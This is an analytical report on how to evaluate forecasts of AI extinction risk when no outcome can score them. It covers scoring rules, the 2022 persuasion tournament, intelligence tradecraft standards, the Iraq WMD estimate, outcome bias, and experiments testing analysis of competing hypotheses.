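# Judging Arguments about AI Risk by Their Reasoning When No Outcome Can Score Them

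## Why a single rare event cannot score a forecast

A probability forecast states how likely an event is, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow or a 3% chance that a given bank fails this year. Weather services, intelligence analysts and prediction markets make such forecasts in large numbers, and researchers judge them by comparing the stated probabilities with what later happened. Researchers have also begun to ask how likely it is that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a global catastrophe or human extinction.

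In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which participants forecast threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. The participants were specialists, including AI experts, and superforecasters, whom researchers had selected for their high accuracy in past tournaments of short-range questions. Hadshar, in a summary written with the institute, gives each group's median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100, with extinction defined as a fall in world population below 5,000. The median was 0.38% among the superforecasters and 3% among the AI experts. The experts' figure is about eight times the superforecasters', and a government might reasonably act differently depending on which it believed. The obvious way to find out who is right is to wait and compare the forecasts with what happens.

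### How scoring works

The usual measure is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for checking weather forecasts. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave rain a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry, while someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time. Some authors double the score, which makes the worst possible score 2 instead of 1.

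Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, a system for testing AI forecasters on prediction-market questions, set out the algebra behind the score. If the true probability of an event is q and the forecaster says p, the score to expect is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The left-hand term is the forecaster's error. It is zero only when p equals q, so nobody can improve their expected score by stating a number other than the one they believe. The right-hand term is the randomness of the event itself, which is the same for everyone who answers the question. This randomness can easily outweigh the error on any one question, and it averages out only over many questions.

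Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. Events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 10% happen about one time in ten. Calibration is worth having, but it is not the same as skill. *Calibeating* (2022) gives an example in which it rains on odd days and never on even ones. One forecaster says 100% on odd days and 0% on even days, and another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, since it rains on half the days that the second forecaster rated at 50%, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second a worse score of 0.25. Calibration is also a property of a set of forecasts, so a single forecast of 3% can't be checked for it because there is no frequency to compare it with.

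Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculated how many resolved questions it takes to detect a forecaster's advantage over a market price. They assumed that each question was about as likely to go one way as the other and that the forecaster and the market typically differed by 15 percentage points. They allowed a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing a real advantage. Detecting an average advantage of 0.02 in Brier score then takes about 350 questions, an advantage of 0.01 about 1,400, and one of 0.005 about 5,600.

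Those questions are near coin-tosses, and an average over a mixed set can hide how well a forecaster predicts rare events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) considers a set of 100 questions, half of them coin-tosses and half of them rare events with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who gets every rare event exactly right but is clueless about the coin-tosses averages about 0.125. A forecaster who is clueless about the rare events but somewhat better than chance on the coin-tosses averages about 0.10, which is the better score. Tetlock and Mellers (2014) argue in *Judging political judgment* that a good score for predicting the weather in Phoenix, where it seldom varies, means less than the same score in St. Louis. They also argue that the most accurate analyst in a tournament might be one who failed to predict World War III but made no other mistakes.

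### What an uneventful century would show

Suppose that 2100 arrives and humanity is still here. The superforecasters' median gave this result a probability of 99.62%, the experts' median 97%. Treat the two medians as rival hypotheses. By Bayes' rule, the odds between them should then shift by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what happened:

0.9962 / 0.97 ≈ 1.03.

If extinction did not occur, someone who began with 50% on each hypothesis would end with 50.7% on the lower one. The Brier scores would be about 0.00001 for the superforecasters and 0.0009 for the experts, a difference of less than 0.001 in the superforecasters' favour. Extinction would be stronger evidence, favouring the experts by close to 8 to 1, but both groups consider it very unlikely, and it would leave few or no people to compare the forecasts.

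A longer run of cases would help. Imagine a class of independent events that a forecaster rates at 1% each, when the true rate is 3%. Every event that happens multiplies the odds in favour of 3% by three. Every event that fails to happen multiplies them by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98. Logarithms turn these multiplications into additions, so the average gain per case is

0.03 × ln(0.03/0.01) + 0.97 × ln(0.97/0.99) ≈ 0.0132.

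Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to ln 20, which is about 3.0. Dividing 3.0 by 0.0132 gives roughly 230 cases.

That figure is an average, and the actual result depends partly on luck. A true rate of 3% should produce about seven events in 230 cases, which would put the odds at about 23 to 1 in favour of 3%. But nearly one time in five, that rate will produce four events or fewer, and four events would slightly favour 1%. If the true rate is 1%, reaching 20 to 1 against 3% takes longer, about 325 cases on average. The tournament's medians are further apart, so telling them apart at those odds would take fewer cases, about 83 if the experts are right and about 160 if the superforecasters are. With no extinctions at all, reaching the same odds for the superforecasters would take 113 separate worlds that all survived to 2100.

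Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor arrive at far larger numbers in an essay for policymakers, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. F always reports it, and G does too, except that G never goes below 1%. The events' probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. They calculate that an examiner would need on the order of a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that F comes out ahead on the Brier score. The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to whatever actually happened, would require about a hundred million. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) prefer logarithmic scores for questions of this kind because they reflect differences between tiny probabilities that barely change the Brier score.

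Much of that hundred million arises because F and G forecast different events, so chance variation in the outcomes does not cancel between them. If both forecast the same questions, and only those on which they disagreed were counted, the logarithmic score should separate them after roughly a thousand. The essay's conclusion that a habit of overestimating tail risks is "simply empirically undetectable" is therefore too strong for events that recur. An event with a single trial still falls far short of either number.

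### Five ways to go without an answer

Outcome feedback means learning whether a forecast event happened and scoring the forecast against the result. It can fail for several reasons, which people tend to conflate when they call AI risk unforecastable.

The problem is mildest when an event is rare but keeps happening somewhere. Asteroid impacts are the standard case. Nobody has watched an impact large enough to end civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small ones, and the relation between size and frequency lets them extrapolate to the large. Waiting longer or gathering a bigger sample solves the problem. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, show how completely a bigger sample can solve it when history is easy to rerun. They paused simulated cities in an open-source version of the game SimCity, replayed each one 1,000 times from the same moment, and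 asked 24 language models for the chances of various later events. They scored forecasts of the rare events by the average logarithmic gain per case, as in the calculation above. The events rated as rare had a true average probability of 1.5%, and every model overestimated it, with average forecasts ranging from 5% to 30%.

Smaller AI accidents may become common enough for forecasters to build up a record on them. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from mid-2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 some AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Building a record would require such events to recur, and extinction can happen only once.

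Some events happen once or never, whatever their probability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) discusses this problem for the arrival of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across the whole range of mental work. It notes that there are no resolved forecasts of this event, and that good calibration on narrow, short-term questions does not guarantee good calibration on this one. The usual reply is that every event belongs to some comparison class, a set of similar past cases from which to estimate a frequency. Philip Tetlock, who pioneered forecasting tournaments, has said that a Greek exit from the euro looked unique in 2015 but could also be classed as a negotiation failure, a withdrawal from an international agreement and a forced currency conversion. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that uniqueness is a matter of degree, but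 they deny that the classes proposed for human extinction from AI (the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution, accidents with mass deaths) contain any information about losing control of a superintelligent machine. A forecaster's record on other questions may still count for something here, but how much is disputed.

The outcome of a question about 2100 would also come too late to inform decisions in the 2020s, even if the event had a 50% probability and could be repeated a hundred times. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock observe that rigorous answers to the questions most relevant to policy may take decades, when it may be too late to act on them. Long delays may also make forecasters less disciplined. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants in the tournament looked for evidence to confirm their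 views as the risk of embarrassing feedback receded.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that estimates based on observed frequencies will systematically understate the risk of catastrophes that nobody survives to record, because anyone able to look back must find a past without one. On the strongest reading of that argument, survival to 2100 would be no evidence, and the ratio of 1.03 would fall to 1.

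Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, rejects the inference. Thomas argues that what people ought to believe depends on the evidence they have, and that it is not important in itself that they could not easily have had different evidence. In one of the paper's comparisons, a man seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and finds that none of them has died of a heart attack. He learns next to nothing about the diet from this. If he had picked ten people at random in their youth and all ten had lived to 100, he would have learned a good deal. Forecasts written down in 2022 look more like the second study, since the forecasters fixed the question before anyone knew the answer. On that reasoning the ratio of 1.03 stands. The disagreement matters for risk estimates that rest on billions of years of geology, but over a single century the evidence is worth very little on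 one view and nothing on the other.

Finally, a policy may prevent the event and so hide what would have happened without the policy. Suppose a forecaster gives AI catastrophe a 10% chance, a government reads the forecast and restricts the most dangerous systems, and no catastrophe follows. If the 10% already allowed for the government's response, the outcome counts against the forecast as it would against any other. If the 10% was the risk without any response, the outcome cannot score it, because the government did respond. Lee and colleagues could run their simulated epidemics with and without a vaccine, but the real world has, in their words, "only a single timeline". Some forecasters in the 2026 survey expected warning events to lead to protective rules before an AI catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity. That expectation lowers a forecast without implying that the technology is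 any safer.

Even the baseline is hard to define. A reader who replied to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that one can state the risk from asteroids without human intervention. AI has no such natural baseline, because companies work to make their systems controllable as part of making them useful.

If AI caused human extinction by 2100, nobody would be left to score the forecast. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would leave plenty of people to record it, but both forecasts concern events without close precedent, resolve too late to guide present decisions, and depend on what governments do in the meantime. Even if the catastrophe did not happen, people could still disagree about whether the forecast was wrong. Tetlock and Mellers describe two defences open to anyone who gave a high probability to an event that did not occur: it almost happened, or it has not happened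 yet. Either defence can be sound. For example, Tetlock and Mellers note that if a given date passes without a fatal clash between Chinese and Japanese forces in the East China Sea, policymakers may have little reason to feel reassured.

Forecasting researchers have devised ways to score forecasts without an outcome, such as rewarding people for predicting one another's forecasts. Participants in the 2022 tournament also wrote down the reasons for their numbers, and we can examine those reasons now, decades before 2100. The question is whether we can use them to rank the forecasters if we cannot use outcomes.

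## What it means to judge the reasoning instead

Process quality means how well someone reached and justified a judgement, as assessed by a person who does not know whether the judgement was right. The phrase can refer to a procedure, a text or a train of thought. A participant in the 2022 tournament might look up how often past technologies have caused mass deaths, break the question about AI into steps and compare notes with others. Those actions would be her procedure, and the three paragraphs she then posts to defend a figure of 1% would be her text. Her train of thought may match neither, for example if she settled on 1% in the first minute and did everything else to support it.

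Readers can read the whole written argument, and they can check the writer's procedure if she kept notes. But they can't observe her thinking, and she may misremember it herself. So judging the reasoning usually means judging a text, in the hope that a good text is a sign of good thinking.

The quality of an argument's reasoning is easy to confuse with its accuracy, persuasiveness, length or transparency. A careful forecaster can still get the answer wrong, and a fluent writer can persuade readers with a weak case. A longer argument has room for more evidence but also for more padding. An argument can be transparent about what its conclusion rests on and still be flawed, though transparency makes the flaws easier to find.

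Expertise is a quality of the person making an argument. In *Experts* (2001), a paper on how lay people can choose between rival authorities, the philosopher Alvin Goldman defines an expert as someone who has many true beliefs about a subject and the skill to answer new questions with them. He also allows a weaker sense, in which an expert knows the existing evidence and what prominent people in the field think of it. A person could be an AI expert in the weaker sense and still be badly wrong about the risk of extinction.

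### The nine tradecraft standards

US intelligence agencies have official written criteria for good analysis, which they call tradecraft standards. The National Intelligence University traces the standards to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and to a National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, in which the agencies jointly concluded that Iraq had active programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction. The United States and its allies invaded in 2003 and found none. The attacks and the estimate prompted Congress to require, in a 2004 law, that someone evaluate the quality of the agencies' analysis. Intelligence Community Directive 203 put the requirement into practice in 2007.

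The directive demands objectivity, political independence and timeliness, as well as good tradecraft. Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, list the nine tradecraft standards in the 2015 version. In slightly simplified wording, an analyst should:

1. describe the quality and credibility of sources, data and methods;
2. express and explain the uncertainty in major judgements;
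3. separate the underlying information from assumptions and judgements;
4. analyse alternatives;
5. show relevance to the customer and address implications;
6. argue clearly and logically;
7. explain how a judgement has changed or why it has stayed the same;
8. make accurate judgements;
9. use effective visual information where appropriate.

Relevance to the customer and good charts make a report more useful, but they have little to do with whether its reasoning is sound. The eighth standard is accuracy, which an evaluator usually can't know when the report comes out. Marcoci and colleagues used a simplified version of the official rating scale, in which evaluators marked this standard as "unclear" (0 points), "conditioned" (2) or "unconditioned" (3). These labels seem to describe how definite a judgement is. If so, a firm judgement that later proves false can score higher than a conditional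 one that proves true. Anyone testing whether good process leads to accuracy should leave this standard out, because otherwise the test would partly compare accuracy with itself.

Marcoci and colleagues review objections to the standards. Some critics call the standards common sense that analysts had largely followed long before 2004. Others argue that good analysis depends on insight, which no set of procedures can capture. If the first objection is right, the 2002 estimate was produced in a system that already largely followed the standards, which is awkward for anyone who hopes that standards prevent errors.

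### Four hard cases

The 2002 Iraq estimate is a well-known case of a wrong result from reasoning that was at least partly sound. In *Why Intelligence Fails*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (2010) distinguishes an estimate that turns out wrong from analysis that falls short of what one could reasonably expect. The Iraq estimate was wrong, and the analysis behind it also had faults. Analysts expressed too much certainty, offered no general alternative explanation of Saddam Hussein's behaviour, and overlooked the significance of expected evidence that was missing.

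Jervis nevertheless argues that their conclusion was the most plausible one. Saddam had used chemical weapons before and had the money, technicians and motive to rebuild his programmes. He also had no other apparent reason to obstruct inspectors. In fact, Saddam wanted to look armed to keep power at home and deter Iran. His scientists would not account for missing anthrax because they had dumped it near one of his palaces and feared his anger if he found out. Jervis thinks that analysts who made no errors of tradecraft would have reached the same conclusion, but with much less certainty.

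Less certainty would still have been an improvement. Suppose better analysis had lowered the agencies' probability from 95% to 75%. They would still have thought Iraq probably had the weapons, but their Brier score would have improved from about 0.90 to 0.56. A single outcome can't even establish that 75% was too high. Wolf makes this point about the Iraqi weapons in *Looking Backward and Forward*, where he argues that an estimate that something is probable may have been correct even if the thing is not found.

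The estimate also shows how much a written argument can differ from the thinking behind it. Analysts studied Iraq's imports of aluminium tubes and reports of mobile biological laboratories. Their papers rarely mentioned Saddam's past conduct, although Jervis believes it strongly influenced how they read the evidence. They left it out partly because they did not understand their own thinking. A reader who rated only the papers would have missed one of the main reasons for the conclusion.

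A lucky guess is the opposite case, a right answer without good reasoning behind it. Real cases are often more mixed than a pure guess. The State Department's intelligence bureau rightly rejected reports that Iraq was making a serious effort to buy uranium from Niger. According to Jervis, its analysts found the idea implausible because Iraq would be bound to get caught, and they had not read the evidence more carefully than their colleagues. They were right to doubt the uranium reports, but almost everyone who relied on plausibility in the same way was wrong about Iraq's weapons programmes.

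A careful argument from a false premise is hard to grade. Much of the case that Iraq had a mobile biological weapons programme came from an informant known as Curve Ball. Marcoci and colleagues recount that the only US intelligence official to have met him raised doubts with the CIA about his credibility. An analyst who never heard of those doubts could reason impeccably from Curve Ball's reports, but her agency's procedure would still be poor because the warning did not reach her. Anyone rating process quality therefore has to specify whether they are rating the person or the organisation.

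Finally, an expert may be right without being able to say why. A doctor who has looked at thousands of scans might reliably spot a tumour but explain only that the image looks wrong. She would score low on most of the nine standards. In *The ODNI Rating Scale*, a critique of the official scale, van Gelder (2019) asks how the method treats expertise. The doctor can at least point to a record of correct diagnoses, but a machine-learning researcher with an equally good hunch about human extinction has no such record. Nobody can distinguish that hunch from a guess, so judging written reasoning will discard some real knowledge.

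### Outcome bias

People find it hard to judge a decision without being influenced by its result. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decides to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when they read that the operation succeeded and −0.05 when they read that the man died. Across all the matched cases, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher after a success than after a failure.

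Outcomes are sometimes legitimate evidence about a decision. If an investigator does not know what the people in charge knew, a crash is some reason to suspect that they ignored a warning. Baron and Hershey ruled this out by giving the students all the relevant information the decision-maker had, including the probability of death, so the result of the operation was no further evidence about the quality of the decision.

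Each student rated both versions of a case, and many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, which probably made the bias look smaller. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the heart-surgery cases with 692 people, who each saw only one version (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, 2023). The gap between ratings after a success and after a failure was larger, at 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, and was still 0.64 among people who said outcomes should not count.

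The same bias may affect how people judge the intelligence analysis on Iraq. In *The mother of all post-mortems*, a review of Britain's official inquiry into the war, Jervis (2017) doubts that anyone can avoid judging processes partly by their results. He suggests that if Saddam had turned out to have active weapons programmes, few people would have noticed or cared that analysts had been too certain and had not examined their assumptions.

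Nobody yet knows whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, so outcome bias can't affect anyone who judges the forecasts now. But a reader's own opinion can have a similar effect. Someone who finds the idea of an AI catastrophe absurd may mark down any argument for it, and someone who expects one may be too generous. Plausibility should still count for something. Jervis points out in his book that scientists regularly reject results that contradict basic laws, and are right to do so.

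### Reliabilism and the generality problem

Philosophers disagree about what makes reasoning good. Reliabilism holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually yields true beliefs. Evidentialism holds that a belief is justified if it fits the person's evidence, so an evidentialist could praise a well-argued forecast without asking how often such forecasts come true. A government that wants to act on the forecast has to ask this, because it needs some assurance that well-argued forecasts tend to be closer to the truth. The proposal to judge reasoning instead of outcomes therefore requires something like reliabilism, applied to accurate probabilities rather than true beliefs.

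Reliabilism faces the generality problem. Any piece of reasoning belongs to many types of process, and these types can differ in reliability. In 2002 the analysts were inferring a government's activities from its past behaviour and apparent interests, which Jervis thinks usually gives the right answer. They were also inferring the plans of an isolated dictator with a corrupt regime and a self-defeating strategy, and the same approach is much less likely to work in that kind of case. Both descriptions are true, and reliabilism alone gives no way to choose between them.

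Arguments about AI raise the same difficulty. Suppose a forecaster argues that engineers will keep advanced AI under control because they have learned to control other dangerous technologies. We could class this as extrapolation from the history of technology, which has many past cases, or as a prediction about the first machines to surpass people at most mental work, which has none. So the dispute over which comparison class to use for extinction recurs when we choose one for the method. We can judge the method without waiting for the outcome of this forecast, but we still need outcomes from its other uses to know whether it is any good.

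### How an outsider can choose between experts

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice could have for trusting one expert over another: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, third parties' appraisals of their expertise (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records. He thinks track records may be the novice's best source. Most people can't work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on the day can see whether one happens. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right can earn the trust of people who know no astronomy.

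Arguments can help a novice directly or indirectly. To use an argument directly, the novice must judge whether its premises are true and whether they support the conclusion, which often takes knowledge that a novice lacks. To use arguments indirectly, the novice watches how the experts respond to each other. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, the novice may infer that the first knows more. Goldman admits that speed and polish are poor signs of this, since a skilled debater can acquire them without the knowledge.

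Levy (2024) argues in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that this indirect evidence is of little use when both sides are practised debaters. Smooth rebuttals show familiarity with the issues and skill in rhetoric, and a well-prepared industry spokesman may beat a real climate scientist in debate. More generally, Levy argues that novices can't apply Goldman's criteria deeply enough to settle such disputes without the expertise they lack.

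Counting heads requires care too. Suppose that experts X and Y both believe a hypothesis H. Goldman's analysis implies that a novice should multiply the odds on H by

When two people, X and Y, both believe a claim H, the strength of their agreement as evidence for H is the product of two ratios: [P(X believes H | H) / P(X believes H | not H)] × [P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and not H)]. The first ratio is how many times more likely X is to believe H if H is true than if it is false. The second is the same ratio for Y, given that X believes H.

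The left-hand ratio is the evidence from X, and the right-hand ratio is what Y adds. If Y would agree with X 80% of the time whether or not H is true, the right-hand ratio is 0.8/0.8 = 1 and Y adds nothing. This can happen even if Y isn't a blind follower. A hundred forecasters who all took their view from the same few essays may provide little more evidence than the essays themselves. Levy points out that assessing independence is a job for specialists, because scientists properly rely on one another all the time and an outsider can't easily tell when they do so too much.

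Signs of bias are often easier for a novice to find. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. That difference is a good reason for suspicion, but it does not show which favourable studies were wrong. Because nobody has a track record on extinction itself, we have to rely more on the quality of the arguments than we would in most disputes between experts.

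### The argument in four premises

The case for judging reasoning when no outcome is available can now be set out as an argument:

1. Raters can apply standards of reasoning consistently.
2. The standards capture good reasoning.
3. Good reasoning yields more accurate judgements.
4. This holds for judgements about advanced AI too.

If all four are true, a forecast about AI with better reasoning behind it deserves more weight, other things being equal.

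The first three premises follow Marcoci and colleagues' analysis of Directive 203. Their experiments with student raters tested consistency and the match with good reasoning, and they left the link with accuracy for later work. They quote Tetlock and Mellers, who had earlier called the intelligence community's faith in that link a "massive institutional bet". This report adds the fourth premise because a link between reasoning and accuracy on ordinary questions might not extend to a technology without close precedent.

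Consistency alone would not be enough, since raters could agree perfectly because they all reward length or confidence. The standards would also have to describe good reasoning, and good reasoners would have to be more accurate than others on average. Better reasoning would probably have left the Iraq estimate's conclusion wrong, but good reasoners could still be more accurate across many cases.

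The argument also requires "reasoning" to mean the same thing throughout. Raters judge a text, but a forecast's accuracy depends on the thinking and procedure that produced it. Someone who forms a view by instinct and then writes an excellent defence of it will get a high rating, which is little evidence that the instinct was sound. This is more likely if an organisation rewards people for high ratings, since they then have a reason to write for the raters. Supporting the argument therefore requires evidence that accuracy goes with qualities a reader can find in the text, not just evidence that good thinking improves accuracy.

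## Analysis of competing hypotheses and its experimental record

Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) is a procedure for choosing between rival explanations of the same evidence. The analyst rates each item of evidence against each hypothesis and favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. ACH is among the best known of the structured analytic techniques, which require analysts to write out their hypotheses, evidence and assumptions so that others can check them. Researchers can directly test whether good reasoning, by one official standard, yields more accurate judgements. They can teach ACH to some analysts, let others work as they like, and compare the accuracy of the two groups.

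### Heuer's eight steps

Richards Heuer devised analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) at the CIA for analysts working on especially hard problems. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) republished articles he wrote for the agency between 1978 and 1986, which drew on research in cognitive psychology. According to the book's chapter on ACH, analysts usually pick the answer that seems most likely, look for evidence that supports it, and stop when they have enough, though most of that evidence may fit other answers equally well. Working this way reflects confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out, or give too much weight to, support for what one already believes.

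ACH is meant to counter the bias in eight steps:

1. Identify the possible hypotheses, preferably with colleagues who see the problem differently.
2. List the significant evidence and arguments for and against each one, including assumptions and any expected evidence that is missing.
3. Draw a matrix with hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side, and rate every item against every hypothesis.
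4. Reword the hypotheses where necessary and remove items that do not help to tell them apart.
5. Rank the hypotheses tentatively, trying to disprove them rather than prove them.
6. Check how much the ranking depends on a few items that might be wrong or misleading.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, not just the favourite.
8. Name future developments that would suggest events are taking a different course.

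The third step differs most from ordinary practice because an analyst who works across a row has to ask whether an item of evidence favors some hypotheses over others. The chapter illustrates this with a patient's high temperature, which is good evidence that the patient is ill but poor evidence about which illness it is.

The chapter concedes that no procedure can guarantee a correct answer, but says that ACH does "guarantee an appropriate process of analysis" and raises the odds of being right. Its main example is India's nuclear tests of 1998, which US intelligence did not expect because it had seen no sign of them. According to the chapter, ACH would have led analysts to consider that India might be hiding its preparations, and to ask whether they could expect to see evidence if it was. That is good advice, but the example was chosen in hindsight.

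The technique was optional for years. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) reports that the 2004 law prompted by the September 2001 attacks and the intelligence failure over Iraq made structured techniques mandatory, as part of reforms meant to correct analysts' biases. Most analysts' training soon included them, and Britain and other Western countries made similar reforms. A US government handbook from 2009 calls ACH "a highly effective technique" for large amounts of data but cites no evidence.

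### Why the scoring rule can pick the wrong hypothesis

In the version now taught, analysts rate how consistent each item of evidence is with each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent), and then add up only the negative ratings. In an example from Mandel and colleagues, five items get ratings of {2, 2, 2, 2, −2} for hypothesis A and {0, 0, 1, 0, −1} for hypothesis B. A's total is −2 and B's is −1, so B ranks higher, although four of the five items strongly favour A.

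Bayes' rule uses all five items. It requires the probability of seeing each item if A is true, and the probability of seeing it if B is true. Suppose a rating of 2 corresponds to a probability of 0.9, 1 to 0.7, 0 to 0.5, −1 to 0.3 and −2 to 0.1.

| Item | Probability if A is true | Probability if B is true | Ratio, A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.80 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.80 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.29 |
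| 4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.80 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.33 |

If the items are independent once we know which hypothesis is true, we can multiply the ratios to get about 2.5. Someone who began by thinking A and B equally likely should now give A a probability of 71%, whereas ACH ranks A second.

The reversal depends on how strongly the fifth item counts against A. If its probability under A were below about 4%, Bayes' rule would favour B, as the scoring rule does, and if A made it impossible, A would be ruled out however well the other items supported it. The scoring rule therefore works best when a negative rating means that the evidence nearly refutes the hypothesis.

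Mandel and colleagues suspect that the rule comes from a misreading of the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that observations can refute a scientific theory but never prove it, as one black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white. But Popper's point concerns universal claims, and intelligence analysts mostly deal with particular ones, such as whether Iran is developing a nuclear weapon. A single report will seldom rule out either answer, because the source may be mistaken or something unlikely may have happened, so the analyst has to weigh the evidence on both sides.

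ACH also has no step for base rates, meaning how common each possibility was before the evidence came in. If cases like this one turn out to be A only 20% of the time, the same five items should leave A at 38% and B at 62%. The ACH totals stay at −2 and −1 whatever the starting odds, so the rule would pick B, the likelier hypothesis here, only by luck.

The procedure also doesn't define "consistent". An analyst could take it to mean how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, how likely the hypothesis is given the evidence, or just a feeling that the two go together. Even analysts who agree about the evidence can reach different rankings. Suppose three analysts agree that five items of evidence all count weakly against A, and that three of the five also count somewhat more strongly against B. They all score A at −5. The first gives −2 readily and scores B at −6, which makes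 A likelier. The second saves −2 for extreme cases and scores B at −3, which makes B likelier. The third scores B at −5, which makes a tie. Mandel and colleagues, who devised the example, state the first two results the wrong way round, but the three rankings still differ.

Heuer's original chapter is less mechanical than the scoring rule. He lets analysts enter probabilities instead of pluses and minuses, and he describes a count of the minuses as only a rough ranking. *Extending Heuer's Analysis of Competing Hypotheses Method to Support Complex Decision Analysis* (Valtorta, Huhns and colleagues, 2005) develops the probabilistic version further by representing an ACH problem as a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables with a probability for each link. Heuer also tells analysts who disagree with their matrix to add whatever they left out, until it reflects their best judgement. This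 may improve the analysis, but it also lets them adjust the matrix to fit a conclusion they had already reached.

A ranking of hypotheses is not enough to settle a dispute about AI risk. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and AI experts put it at 3%. Both groups considered extinction less likely than survival, so a matrix that ranked those two outcomes correctly would not help decide between their estimates.

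### Fifty analysts and four tribes

Mandel and colleagues tested ACH with 50 UK intelligence analysts who were attending a training course and had 14 months of experience on average. They randomly assigned half of the analysts to learn ACH and use it on a test problem. The other half worked on the problem however they liked and received the training afterwards.

The analysts had to estimate the probability that a man from an invented region belonged to each of its four tribes. The Acanda made up 5% of the population, the Bango 20%, the Conda 30% and the Dengo 45%. The analysts read how common each of 12 characteristics was in each tribe, and which ones the man had. For example, he was under 40, as were 90% of the Conda and Dengo but only 10% of the Acanda and Bango. Under Bayes' rule, if the characteristics are independent within each tribe, the answers are 46% for Conda, 31% for Dengo, 15%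 for Bango and 8% for Acanda.

This problem is hard for ACH. Without the base rates, the same calculation puts the Acanda first, at 36% to the Conda's 33%. Under the scoring rule, all four tribes tie at −7 if an analyst gives a tribe −2 for each of the man's characteristics that is only 10% likely among its members, −1 for each that is 25% likely, and no penalty for any that is at least 40% likely.

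The researchers measured error as the average gap between an analyst's four probabilities and the Bayesian answers. It was 0.26 in the ACH group and 0.21 in the control group. The difference was not statistically significant, and the 95% confidence interval runs from ACH reducing error by 0.02 to increasing it by 0.11. ACH also did not significantly improve the order in which analysts ranked the tribes. Both groups did better than random numbers, which had an average error of 0.33, but they would have done better still by ignoring all the information and answering 25% four times, which gives an error of about 0.135.

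One reason for the large errors is that the analysts' probabilities added up to far more than 1. The man had to belong to exactly one of the four tribes, so the four probabilities should have summed to 1, but on average they summed to 1.77 in the ACH group and 1.54 in the control group. Again, the difference between the groups was not significant. The analysts also judged whether he came from one of the two friendly tribes or one of the two hostile ones, and those two probabilities summed to close to 1 (0.95 with ACH and 0.98 without it).

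Psychologists call this pattern the unpacking effect. People give the parts of an event a higher total probability than they give the whole. In an earlier experiment by Mandel, students estimated the probability of a terrorist attack, of an attack by Al Qaeda, and of an attack by anyone else. The last two estimates added up to 2.4 times the first on average. One explanation is that people judge each possibility by the support they can find for it, so several possibilities can all seem likely. ACH does not require analysts to check what their probabilities add up to.

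The ACH group was, however, much better at judging which evidence was useful. Analysts in both groups rated how useful each characteristic was for identifying the man's tribe, and the researchers compared these ratings with how much each characteristic improves the chance of a correct identification. The average correlation was .68 with ACH and only .17 without it. Rating every item against every hypothesis apparently taught people which evidence mattered.

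This did not make their answers more accurate. In the control group, analysts who rated the evidence well tended to have smaller errors (a correlation of −.42), but in the ACH group the two were almost unrelated (−.10). Mandel and colleagues suggest that the crude way of adding up the ratings wasted what the analysts had learned about the evidence. They had not predicted this result, and it needs to be replicated because each group had about 25 people. If it is, a reader could correctly judge that an analyst had assessed the evidence well and still learn little about whether the conclusion was accurate.

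### Repairing the numbers afterwards

Probabilities that break the rules of probability are incoherent, and a simple calculation can repair them. The researchers replaced each analyst's numbers with the set that sums to 1 and minimizes the sum of the squared changes. As long as no number would fall below zero, this means subtracting an equal share of the excess from each one. In their example, an analyst answers {.2, .3, .4, .3}, which totals 1.2, so each number loses a quarter of the .2 excess, leaving {.15, .25, .35, .25}. The squared changes add up to .01, and the square root of that sum, .10, measures how incoherent the original answers were.

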